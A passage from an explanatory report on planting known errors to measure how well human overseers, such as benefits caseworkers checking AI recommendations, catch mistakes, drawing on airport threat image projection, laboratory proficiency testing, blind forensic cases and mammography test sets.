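For each planted error, the office should record whether the caseworker flagged it, their final decision and the reason they gave. Matching that reason to the error can be difficult. Litvak used an AI model to compare reviewers' comments with the planted errors, and the first attempts at automating this were too simplistic. A person should check the doubtful matches.

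The most serious objection is that a planted error could hurt a claimant. The office can largely avoid this by building seeds from copies of closed claims, with names and other identifying details changed. Nobody is waiting for the outcome of these copies, so a caseworker who wrongly refuses one harms no one. Real claimants still wait slightly longer because caseworkers spend time on seeds, and the office still has to protect the personal data in the old files.

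Planting an error in a live claim is riskier than planting one in a fictitious file. The software has to keep the original recommendation, hold back any payment or letter, reveal the planted error as soon as the caseworker has decided, and then ask for a new decision on the real claim. An office whose software cannot do this automatically should not plant errors in live claims. The case for fictitious files is even stronger in medicine, because a hospital that planted a dangerous omission in a draft reply to a real patient could delay urgent care even if it stopped the draft before it was sent.

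Seeds can also do harm when people catch them. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like a bomb on an X-ray. It was a test image, but the software failed to display the words "This is a test", as Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*. Staff searched for the bag, could not find the device and evacuated the airport. AviationPros, an aviation news site, reported that security checkpoints closed for two hours and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late.

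The screener had acted correctly, and a caseworker who catches a seed might similarly call an employer or report a claimant for fraud. The office therefore has to withdraw seeds whether caseworkers catch them or miss them, and a supervisor needs a separate way to check whether an item is a seed in case the software fails.

### Feedback and replacement

After missing a planted error, the caseworker should see what it was and where the evidence was, such as the dates on the payslip. Feedback also helps the caseworker judge the AI system accurately, because someone who catches four planted errors a week and takes them for the system's own will think the system is much worse than it is.

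The wording of feedback can mislead overseers. Airport screeners who learn that a suspicious bag contains no test image may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat. Likewise, a message in a benefits office should never suggest that the rest of a claim is in order.

People remember seeds and talk about them. The office should never show a caseworker the same seed twice within a short period, and it should retire seeds that have become common knowledge. Publishing the 100 errors ended their usefulness as a test, which Litvak accepted because others could repeat the exercise with ten new papers. A benefits office can't start over as easily, so it should keep its seeds confidential and add new variants continually.

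### Threat image projection at airports

Airports use the most developed version of this procedure. Their threat image projection (TIP) software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that TIP typically does this for 1 to 4 percent of bags.

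A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the system removes it and the screener re-examines the bag. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. When a screener misses a fictional threat, the system alerts them. The fictional threat exists only on the screen, so missing it endangers nobody, and the real bag still gets a proper check.

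In another version, the system shows a complete image of a bag that never went through the machine. Staff can inspect these images in advance and discard any that look wrong. They can also insert images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. But a screener who can see the conveyor belt will notice that the bag isn't there. Caseworkers have no such physical check, so complete fictitious files are probably the better choice for most offices.

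#### What EU and US rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* sets rules for threat image projection (TIP). The system must display a message when a screener catches a test image, misses one, or raises an alarm with no test image present, and when a projection visibly fails. Until the message appears, the screener must get no sign that a test image is coming or is on the screen. The system must also identify each screener and be able to store their results for at least 12 months.

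Airports can use TIP to meet the recurrent training requirement if the library holds at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. Otherwise, screeners need at least six hours of classroom or computer training and testing every six months. Airports must evaluate each screener's performance every six months, give the screener the results and use them to find weaknesses.

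EU regulation requires national authorities to check regularly that threat image projection systems work correctly and that the images are realistic and up to date. The European Commission's February 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*, did not change these requirements. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the images approved for use, so airports there do not decide alone what counts as a fair test.

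The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employs most airport screeners in the United States. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the TSA's practice as of 2016. TSA policy required security directors to monitor TIP results every month and send any screener who scored below a secret target to remedial training. The TSA could replace images that almost everyone caught and reassess those that people often missed, in case they were unrealistically hard. Reassessing missed images needs care, because if the agency keeps discarding them, scores will rise without anyone improving.

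The policy did not ensure that the tests took place. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of US airports reported no TIP results. The TSA had switched the software off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of compatibility problems, and some older machines could not upload their results automatically. The TSA also had no process for checking whether every airport had submitted its data.

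#### How many images a reliable score needs

Test images vary in difficulty, so a screener can get a low score by being shown harder ones. Buser and colleagues studied how many images a screener must see before these differences average out, using about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation is real and 30 percent is measurement error. To estimate it, they randomly split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether the screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other.

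Reliability rose with the number of images, closely following the standard Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. For example, if a test has a reliability of 0.7, doubling its length raises the reliability to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The gains shrink as the test gets longer, so very high reliability requires many images.

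| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed, first half-year | Average over four years | Images needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about individuals, as a minimum | 159 | 214 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about individuals, ideally | 357 | 481 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 test images in six months, and in the last half-year nobody saw the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9. The number needed grew because the average hit rate rose over the four years. When most screeners score close to the maximum, their scores no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. They recommend replacing more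 images, especially the easy ones, when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

A benefits caseworker who handles 40 claims a day sees 4,400 in half a year, or 110 working days. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9 percent, about 128 of them would be seeds, enough for a reliability of about 0.7. If the claims were complicated and the caseworker handled only ten a day, there would be about 32 seeds and a reliability of about 0.37, so most of the difference between colleagues' scores would be noise. An office with that caseload could still use the pooled results to find out which errors its staff miss, but it should not discipline anyone over a six-month score.

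The airport's figures will not apply exactly to caseworkers, because reliability also depends on how much people differ. If some caseworkers catch nearly everything and others almost nothing, far fewer seeds are needed to tell them apart. Reliability also measures something different from the confidence intervals discussed earlier. If every caseworker in an office caught 95 percent of seeds, reliability would be near zero, but the office would have no cause for concern, provided the seeds were hard enough.

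#### Whether the images look real

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate a sample of test images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene. For example, the software might make a bomb seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or might place a gun on top of a small purse. In earlier interviews, nine screeners said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a short delay, revealed which images were tests.

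Unrealistic images make the test too easy, and screeners may start to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that threat image projection (TIP) still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked real. TIP scores are still informative, since screeners with higher scores also did better in covert tests with real prohibited items. A planted error in a benefits claim could have a similar flaw. For example, if somebody changed only one number, the total might no longer match the figures above it.

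### Data labelling and pharmacies

Companies that train AI models pay people to label data, for example by marking the pedestrians in a photograph. To check the work, the companies commonly hide gold-standard questions, which are items with known answers, among the rest. A worker who gets too many wrong may lose access to the job, and the company may discard that worker's labels. When workers check labels proposed by an AI model, a gold-standard question with a wrong proposed label is a seeded error.

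Planted items are easy to withdraw here because the company already has the right label and can ignore the worker's answer. Workers can lose pay if a gold-standard answer is itself wrong, so they need a way to challenge it. Challenges also help the company find its own mistakes. Companies have an incentive to pick clear-cut items, which cause fewer disputes but are easier than the rest of the work.

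Some US hospitals let specially trained pharmacy technicians check medicines that other technicians have prepared, a task that otherwise falls to a pharmacist. To qualify, candidates typically check a large number of doses among which a supervisor has planted errors, such as the wrong drug or strength. A pharmacist then checks the same doses before they reach patients, to catch the planted errors and any real ones the candidate missed.

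Suppose a hospital requires candidates to check 1,500 doses with 99.8 percent accuracy, which allows three mistakes. If the supervisor has planted only three errors, a candidate who approves every dose without looking will pass. The hospital should instead set one pass mark for catching planted errors and another for avoiding false alarms.

A benefits office could use this arrangement for new caseworkers. A colleague would check all of a new caseworker's decisions until the caseworker had caught enough planted errors to work alone. Passing would show how well the caseworker caught errors at that time, so the office would still need to plant errors later to find out whether they still caught them.

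### Estimating how many errors remain

Seeds can also help an office estimate how many natural errors its caseworkers have missed. The method comes from software testing. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known bugs to a program before testing it and using the share of these that testers found to estimate how many original bugs were left.

Suppose an office plants 50 seeds among 1,000 ordinary recommendations. Its caseworkers find 30 of the seeds and 12 natural errors. If they are equally likely to find a natural error and a seed, the two shares should be about the same:

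natural errors found / all natural errors ≈ seeds found / seeds planted

12 / N ≈ 30 / 50

N ≈ 12 × 50 / 30 = 20

The estimate is 20 natural errors in total, so 8 remain among the recommendations that caseworkers approved.

The estimate assumes that seeds and natural errors are equally easy to find. If caseworkers catch natural errors only half as often as seeds, their detection rate for natural errors is 30 percent instead of 60. The total is then 12 / 0.3 = 40, and 28 errors remain uncaught. The office couldn't tell which rate was correct from its results, because they would be the same in both cases.

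Chance matters less than whether the seeds resemble natural errors. With 30 of 50 seeds found, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 46 to 72 percent, which would put the total number of natural errors between 17 and 26. The real range is wider, because the number of natural errors found also varies by chance. Planting more seeds reduces only the uncertainty about how often caseworkers catch seeds, and does not make the seeds more like natural errors.

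Calculating the estimate separately for each type of error helps. Suppose caseworkers found 27 of 30 planted payslip misreadings and 3 of 20 planted undeclared second jobs. Of the 12 natural errors, 9 were misread payslips and 3 were undeclared second jobs.

| Type of error | Seeds found | Natural errors found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread payslip | 27 of 30 (90%) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
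| Undeclared second job | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| Sum of the two | 30 of 50 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Calculated without separating types | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 | 20 | 8 |

The combined calculation underestimates the remaining errors by more than half and doesn't show that nearly all of them involve second jobs. Three catches are too few for a precise estimate, but an office with these results would know to check second jobs.

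Litvak suggests the same approach for research papers. If reviewers catch only 10 percent of a certain type of planted error, one could assume that the papers contain ten times as many real errors of that type as the reviewers report. Litvak notes that the method fails for errors that nobody catches, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

An office can also test the assumption directly. If its caseworkers approved about 970 of the 1,000 ordinary recommendations, experts could redo a random 250 of the approved ones from scratch. They would expect to find about two errors if 8 remained among the 970, and about seven if 28 did. This is slow, but it is the only part of the exercise that checks for natural errors the caseworkers missed.

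Planted errors don't show how many flags are justified, so that needs a separate check. *To Err Is Human* (2025), an analysis of mistakes in published AI research, used both methods to test an automated checker. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers to see what share the checker would find. They also checked whether 316 potential mistakes it had flagged in 60 published papers were real.

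#### Capture-recapture with two reviewers

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

In an office, two people check the same recommendations without consulting each other. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that they find about half of all errors. Since they found 10, the total is about 20:

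N ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

The method involves no deception and cannot introduce a harmful error, but it doubles the work of checking. It also assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to catch the errors the first caught than the ones the first missed. This is rarely true, because some errors are obvious to everyone. Suppose both reviewers catch all 10 easy errors, and each catches a different 2 of the 20 hard ones. Each finds 12 errors and they share 10, so the estimated total is 14.4, when there are actually 30.

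Litvak's results show how strong this effect can be, at least for AI reviewers. All 11 systems missed 7 of the 100 errors. If the systems had missed errors independently and every error had been equally hard, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been less than 1 in 5,000. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, which makes them more likely to miss the same errors.

If two caseworkers both see the AI's recommendation, the same wrong advice can also mislead them both. Hiding the recommendation from one of them would reduce this problem, but it would not help with evidence that neither can see, such as a payslip missing from the file. Neither would list the resulting error, so the overlap between their lists would not reveal it. With seeding, the office plants the error itself, so it knows the error is there and can tell if nobody catches it.

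## Proficiency testing in clinical laboratories

An office that plants its own errors also decides how hard they are to find, so it can unintentionally make its caseworkers look good. US medical laboratories don't have this control because the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require them to take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends cases with known answers and grades the responses. Laboratories that run only the simplest tests are exempt. About 36,000 laboratories had to take part as of January 2020, according to *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that enforces the law.

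### How the tests work

Federally approved non-profit organisations and government agencies run the tests. The current rules appear in eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. For most substances, the testing body must send at least five samples per event and hold at least three events a year. In glucose testing, for example, a laboratory measures the sugar in five samples and reports its results by a deadline. A result is acceptable if it is within 8 percent or 6 mg/dL of the target value, whichever is greater. The laboratory passes if four of the five results are acceptable. For blood groups, where a mistake can kill a patient during a transfusion, all five results must be acceptable.

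A laboratory that fails one testing event must correct the problem and document the correction. If it fails two events in a row, or two out of three, CMS can limit or suspend its certificate and stop its Medicare payments. The first time this happens, CMS may order training or technical help instead, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record, or it cannot show that it has dealt with the problem. A suspension lasts at least six months and can end only after the laboratory passes two events in a row. A skipped event normally counts as a score of zero.

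With only five samples, chance has a large effect on the result of a single event. The two-out-of-three rule partly makes up for this. The table assumes that a laboratory is equally likely to get each sample right, independently of the others.

| Samples the laboratory gets right in the long run | Chance of failing one event | Chance of failing at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 0.2% |
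| 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 26% | 17% |
| 70% | 47% | 46% |

The rule rarely penalizes a good laboratory, but one that gets three samples in ten wrong has a slightly better than even chance of avoiding a penalty for a year. Over two years, that chance falls below 30 percent. A benefits office could likewise act on repeated low scores instead of a single one.

The correct answer to each sample comes from agreement among laboratories. Either 80 percent of at least ten expert "referee" laboratories or 80 percent of all participants must agree, and the testing body has to try both methods before it can leave a sample ungraded. This works well when laboratories make mistakes independently. If most of them used an instrument with the same fault, the few accurate laboratories would fail.

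CMS issued new limits in 2022 because many of the old ones dated from 1992, when equipment was less precise. The old rules also left out tests that have since become common, such as troponin for heart attacks and haemoglobin A1c for long-term blood sugar. CMS (2023) set 1 January 2025 as the date for implementing the changes.

The choice of limit is partly a matter of judgement. Since 2025, the College of American Pathologists, a professional body that runs many of the tests, has graded the same A1c results twice, using the CLIA limit of 8 percent either side of the target and its own limit of 6 percent. If the target is 7.0, a laboratory that reports 7.5 passes under the CLIA limit but fails under the College's.

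### Special handling and shared answers

A laboratory knows when a proficiency sample arrives, so it can inflate its score by taking more care than usual or by finding out what results other laboratories got.

Extra care with proficiency samples improves a laboratory's test results. Suppose its glucose measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 percent. A single measurement falls within the 8 percent limit 89 percent of the time. If the laboratory measures the proficiency sample four times and reports the average, the result falls within the limit 99.9 percent of the time. The laboratory measures patients' blood only once, so their results still fall within the limit 89 percent of the time.

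CLIA therefore requires laboratories to treat the samples like patients' samples. The usual staff must test them along with the regular workload, by the usual method and the usual number of times. The person who did the work and the laboratory's director sign a statement that the samples were tested this way. The statement gives CMS grounds to act against a laboratory that lied, but it doesn't show how attentive the technician was.

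Laboratories must also not discuss results with each other before the deadline, even if they are two sites of the same company. They must not send a sample to another laboratory for analysis. If a laboratory does this on purpose, CMS can revoke its certificate for at least a year, and any laboratory that receives such a sample must report it. Inspectors have found both kinds of breach among laboratories taking the cytology test.

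These two safeguards can conflict. Some laboratories routinely send doubtful patient samples elsewhere for confirmation, so treating a test sample the same way would break the ban on referral. Under the rules, they must follow their normal procedure up to the point of referral and then stop. A laboratory that refers a test sample by honest mistake faces lighter sanctions the first time. A benefits office would have the same problem if its caseworkers normally asked a colleague about odd claims. Forbidding this during a test would mean not measuring the protection claimants actually get, but allowing it would make each caseworker's own performance harder to judge.

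CMS has also found some laboratories gaming the choice of tests by deciding whether to take part in a microbiology event after looking at how precisely they would have to identify the organisms. It now requires laboratories to identify organisms in these tests as precisely as they do for patients.

### The cytology test

Most CLIA tests assess a laboratory, including its machines, but the cytology test assesses individuals whose work is unusually close to an overseer's. They look at Pap smears, which are slides of cells from the cervix, and try to find the few that show cancer or changes that could lead to it. Technicians called cytotechnologists usually screen the slides first, and pathologists, who are doctors, then interpret the ones that need it. Some pathologists also do the screening themselves.

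Everyone who examines these slides must take the test once a year at their workplace. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets out the stages.

| Attempt | Test | If the person scores below 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 slides in up to 2 hours | Retest within 45 days of the notice of failure |
| Second | 10 slides in up to 2 hours | Further training, and somebody re-examines all their slides until they pass |
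| Third | 20 slides in up to 4 hours | Stop examining slides, complete at least 35 hours of education and pass another 20-slide test |

The answer key is much stricter than a majority vote. Three certified pathologists must all agree on every slide, and a tissue biopsy must confirm any diagnosis of cancer or precancerous changes. Each set contains at least one slide from each of four categories. Pathologists earn points on the 10-slide test as follows:

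| Correct answer | Calls it unsatisfactory | Calls it normal | Calls it low-grade | Calls it high-grade or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory slide | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal or benign | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-grade changes | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| High-grade changes or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

A pathologist who gets nine slides right but calls a cancer slide normal scores 85 and fails. Calling that slide unsatisfactory instead would raise the score to 90, which passes. The difference makes sense because a doctor would normally repeat an unsatisfactory smear, whereas a woman with a "normal" result goes home.

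The scoring also reflects the division of labour. Cytotechnologists get full marks even if they mix up low-grade and high-grade changes, because a pathologist will look at the slide either way, and they get half marks for calling a normal slide abnormal. They can therefore pass with two false alarms, but not by flagging every slide, which would earn 70 points on a set with six normal or unsatisfactory slides and four abnormal ones.

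#### Who failed

The first national round, in 2005, tested 12,831 people, and 9 percent failed. *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* breaks down the results of both the first test and the retest.

| Group | Passed the first test | Passed the retest after failing |
|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 93% of 6,530 | 96% of 435 |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 90% of 5,812 | 92% of 556 |
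| Pathologists working without one | 67% of 468 | 66% of 132 |

Within each group, people who failed the first test passed the retest at about the same rate as the whole group had passed the first test. If the first test had identified the weakest readers, the people who failed it should have done clearly worse on the retest. Either most of the failures were bad luck, or people studied hard in the weeks between the tests. In either case, a single failure was a poor predictor of how someone would do next time compared with colleagues in the same kind of job.

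The difference between the groups looks much more solid, because pathologists who screened alone did far worse both times. Part of the gap may come from the test's rules, which let pathologists who normally see slides after a cytotechnologist take the test with slides that a cytotechnologist from their laboratory has already screened.

CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results* show that the overall failure rate fell to 5 percent in 2006 and 3 percent by 2008. Test-takers may have become better at finding disease or only at taking the test, and the weakest may have stopped taking it. In 2025 the rate was still 3 percent, according to CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*, but 29 of the 183 pathologists working without a cytotechnologist (16 percent) failed.

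#### Objections to the test

Pathologists and cytotechnologists objected to the test from the start. One difficulty is that ten slides cannot reliably separate careful readers from poor ones. If a set contains two high-grade slides, a careful reader who calls such slides normal 5 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of failing for that reason alone. A poor reader who does so 20 percent of the time still has a 64 percent chance of calling neither slide normal. Retests reduce the harm to careful readers, who can lose their work only after failing three times, but they don't catch poor readers who pass by luck.

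A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that the test helps patients. CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing* acknowledged that there was no solid, peer-reviewed evidence that it improved care, but said the results suggested that the test had discouraged pathologists from screening alone, and those who did so had performed worst. Consistent with this, the number of pathologists tested who screened alone fell by 61 percent, from 468 in 2005 to 183 in 2025, while the total number of people tested fell by a third. But pathologists might have stopped screening alone for other reasons, and the decline doesn't show that anyone found more cancers.

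US health agencies responded to the profession's concerns by setting up a group of pathologists, cytotechnologists and officials to consider changes, according to *Informational Supplement* (2006), a government guide to the test. Twenty years later, people taking the test still examine ten slides in two hours every year.

There is also little evidence that proficiency testing works for laboratories in general. Westgard, a website on laboratory quality, quotes a review that found no study unequivocally showing that participation reduces errors on patients' samples. One likely reason is that every US laboratory that runs more than the simplest tests must take part, which leaves no natural comparison group. Even so, a government that copied the system for AI overseers would be relying on a plausible but unproven idea.

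### Open and blind tests

Nearly all of these tests are open, so laboratories know which samples are tests. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, thought it was hard to show that laboratories perform equally well in tests and in routine work. The direct way to find out is to send a laboratory the same sample twice, once openly as a test and once disguised as routine work.

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared results from up to 42 certified laboratories that received the same samples both openly, through the official programme, and disguised as ordinary patients' blood. When the laboratories knew they were being tested, 4.5 percent of the results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7 percent when they didn't know.

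In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on open and blind samples. Seven passed on the open samples but fell below the 80 percent pass mark on the blind ones. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect whether a laboratory passed. The differences may matter little to patients, since a result just outside the limit need not change treatment. The findings are less reassuring for a regulator, because nearly a third of these laboratories passed a test that they would have failed if they had not known they were being tested, and two of them had gross discrepancies.

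Special effort may not explain the whole gap, because errors can also occur when a disguised sample goes through reception, labelling and data entry. Patients' samples go through the same steps, so a blind test should include them. In 2001, a laboratory's result could be off by 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent, whichever was greater. The limit is now 2 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent, so some of the blind results that passed then would fail today, although modern instruments may also be more accurate.

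Laboratories in a 1977 national study also produced more false positives and more false negatives on blind samples than on open ones, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

Workplace drug testing has used blind samples for decades. US federal agencies that test their employees send the laboratory some urine samples with known contents under invented identities. Many contain no drugs, because someone can lose their job over a false positive. These samples come from the laboratory's customer, not from the laboratory itself or its regulator. The Department of Transportation used to require transport employers to send blind samples too. A benefits agency that paid a contractor to review AI recommendations could likewise hide known errors in the files it sent.

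#### The Houston Forensic Science Center

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, began submitting fake cases to its own analysts in 2015. A separate quality division prepares them and knows the expected answers. To make a drink-driving case, for example, staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, invent a driver's name, address and licence number, and put the tubes in an ordinary police kit. The police department issues a real case number, and officers let the division submit requests in their names. By 2018 the centre aimed for fake cases to equal 5 percent of each section's completed work.

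Analysts recognised fake cases from small details. Some noticed that the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer, so quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody using it would have touched it. A firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined it before.

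The centre gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card when they identify a fake case and explain how they knew, and charges them a dollar when they are wrong. This has the drawback of keeping analysts alert to the tests, but it lets the centre estimate how often they recognise one. Analysts completed 901 fake cases between 2015 and 2018. Firearms examiners knew they were being tested in 40 of these, and analysts reported recognising 51 of the other 861, or 6 percent. The true share may be higher if some analysts did not report their suspicions. A benefits office could offer a similar reward, as long as it also scored the caseworker's decision on the claim.

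All 901 cases ended satisfactorily. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, presents the programme as a source of the statistical evidence that American courts want about forensic methods. With no failures in 381 toxicology cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. The evidence is still very limited for some other sections. The limit is about 11 percent for firearms, with 25 cases, and about 26 percent for digital forensics, with 10.

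The standard for "satisfactory" was also lenient in places. A case in which an analyst developed no fingerprints on an object was still satisfactory if the analyst had used the right techniques in the right order. By June 2021, the firearms section had completed 51 blind cases without an unsatisfactory result, but examiners had answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Some of those answers were reasonable because the evidence was of poor quality. A caseworker who can send any difficult claim to a supervisor could also build up a record with no errors, so an audit should count referrals separately from catches and misses.

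The programme was useful even without failures. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the centre added a third check. In another, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in what should have been pure cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. An office that plants errors should check the planted error before blaming a caseworker for an unexpected answer.

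Supplies cost little except in toxicology, where the centre spent about $29,000 on them in 2018, compared with under $1,800 on outside tests. Staff time matters more, and Hundl and colleagues suggest at least two full-time people. The programme was still running in autumn 2025, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026).

The Houston centre writes and grades its own blind cases, so it lacks the outside testing that CLIA provides. Outside bodies could in principle send blind samples too, but they would need the cooperation of whoever normally supplies the work. This could be easier in AI oversight than in forensics, because an outside body could add a fictitious file to the queue through software, without having to disguise physical items such as crowbars or blood tubes.

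### What transfers to AI oversight

Several parts of the laboratory system would work for overseers with little change. An outside body could choose the cases, follow up repeated failures with training before sanctions, and penalise the most dangerous misses most heavily. It could also borrow a scoring formula that CLIA uses for viruses, which deducts credit for reporting something that isn't there:

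score = correct findings / (things to find + false findings)

A laboratory that correctly reports the one virus in a sample but also reports one that is absent scores 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. The caseworker who caught 12 of 20 errors and raised 18 false alarms would score 12/(20 + 18), or 32 percent. The colleague who approves everything would score zero, and someone who rejected all 1,000 recommendations would score 2 percent. This scoring is a clear improvement on overall accuracy, which put the colleague first. The score still depends on the mix of cases, because a test with more correct recommendations has more chances for a false alarm. An office should therefore compare scores only between tests with a similar mix.

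The answer key is harder to transfer. A biopsy can show what was on a slide, and the dates on a payslip can show whether the AI system misread it, but no comparable evidence can settle whether a job applicant deserved an interview or whether a claimant's explanation was believable. A testing body could borrow the 80 percent rule by giving each file to ten experienced caseworkers and grading only the files on which at least eight agree. The caseworkers would have to judge without seeing the AI's recommendation, so that its mistakes could not end up in the answer key.

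This method leaves out the doubtful cases, as the cytology test does by requiring unanimity, so the remaining files would probably be easier than an ordinary day's work. The body should therefore publish the share of files it dropped. If experts agreed on 95 percent of pay calculations but only 40 percent of decisions about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, a good score would be strong evidence about the first kind of decision and weak evidence about the second.

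Glucose is the same everywhere, so thousands of laboratories can take the same test, and the rules require at least ten participants for each substance. Benefits agencies use different AI systems and apply different laws, so there may not be ten offices that could sensibly take the same test. A testing body might have to build a separate test for each system, at much greater cost per overseer, or test general skills such as checking a recommendation against documents.

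AI systems also change. Testing bodies can use the same cancer slide for years, but a collection of AI errors can go out of date with one software update. If the new version reads payslips correctly but sometimes invents an employer, caseworkers who trained and passed on misread payslips have shown that they can catch a mistake the system no longer makes. The testing body would need a steady supply of recent natural errors from the offices that use the system, and it should report which version each score applies to.

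Regulation changes slowly. CMS proposed its new limits in 2019 and put them into practice six years later. Its microbiology rules suggest a way to cope with this delay. The old rules listed examples of organisms that a test might include, and CMS found that testing bodies generally used only those. The new rules name only broad groups, so that testing bodies can add organisms as they become important. A law that listed misread payslips and undeclared second jobs as examples of AI errors would probably lead to tests with only those two errors.

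## Test sets and peer review in radiology

Readers in breast screening look at mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Many readers regularly take tests on cases with known outcomes, and screening programmes also record what they find at work. Researchers can therefore check whether people who score well on these tests also do well in the job, which the cytology results leave open.

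The tests exist because cancer is rare. Readers in England find about 8 cancers for every 1,000 women screened, so someone who does the first reading of 1,500 women's mammograms in a year finds about 12. Clinical records can take several years to show whether a reader meets national standards, according to *Look how far we have come*, an article on training for screening readers. A test set shows a reader 20 cancers in about two hours. At a workshop of the US National Academies, the radiologist Barbara Monsees suggested using test sets to measure how many cancers readers catch, and clinical records to measure how well they avoid false alarms. A benefits office could do much the same, since it has few natural errors to learn from but can check the outcome of every claim a caseworker flags.

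### PERFORMS and BREAST

The British scheme, Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening (PERFORMS), began in 1991. The National Health Service (NHS) requires its readers to take part in "PERFORMS or equivalent", according to *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme*. Each year, readers get two sets of 60 cases.

The organisers and a panel of ten experienced radiologists choose the cases from mammograms contributed by screening centres across the country. A biopsy has confirmed every cancer, and a case counts as normal only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal. The panel prefers difficult cases, because a cancer that everyone finds doesn't help distinguish good readers from poor ones. It also includes a far higher proportion of cancers than readers see at work. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast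 cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten sets in which 27 percent of the breasts contained cancer.

Readers rate each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant) and mark where they see an abnormality. A rating of 3 or more counts as a recall. Across the ten sets, the average reader recalled 87.5 percent of the breasts with cancer and 20.8 percent of those without. When Taib and colleagues counted a cancer as detected only if the reader had marked the right place, the detection rate fell to 83.2 percent. Some readers had evidently recalled a breast with cancer because of something other than the cancer.

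As soon as readers finish a set, they can compare their answers with the biopsy results and the panel's opinion. Once everyone has finished, they also learn how they did compared with their colleagues. The scheme has no fixed pass mark. It looks for outliers, readers whose score falls below a limit that depends on everyone else's:

limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, used quartiles to identify unusually low detection rates among 110 readers from six countries who took a shorter test set. The rates ran from 0 to 100 percent. A quarter of readers scored below 61.1 percent (Q1), and a quarter scored above 88.9 percent (Q3). The lower limit was Q1 minus 1.5 times the gap between Q1 and Q3, or 19.4 percent, and three readers fell below it.

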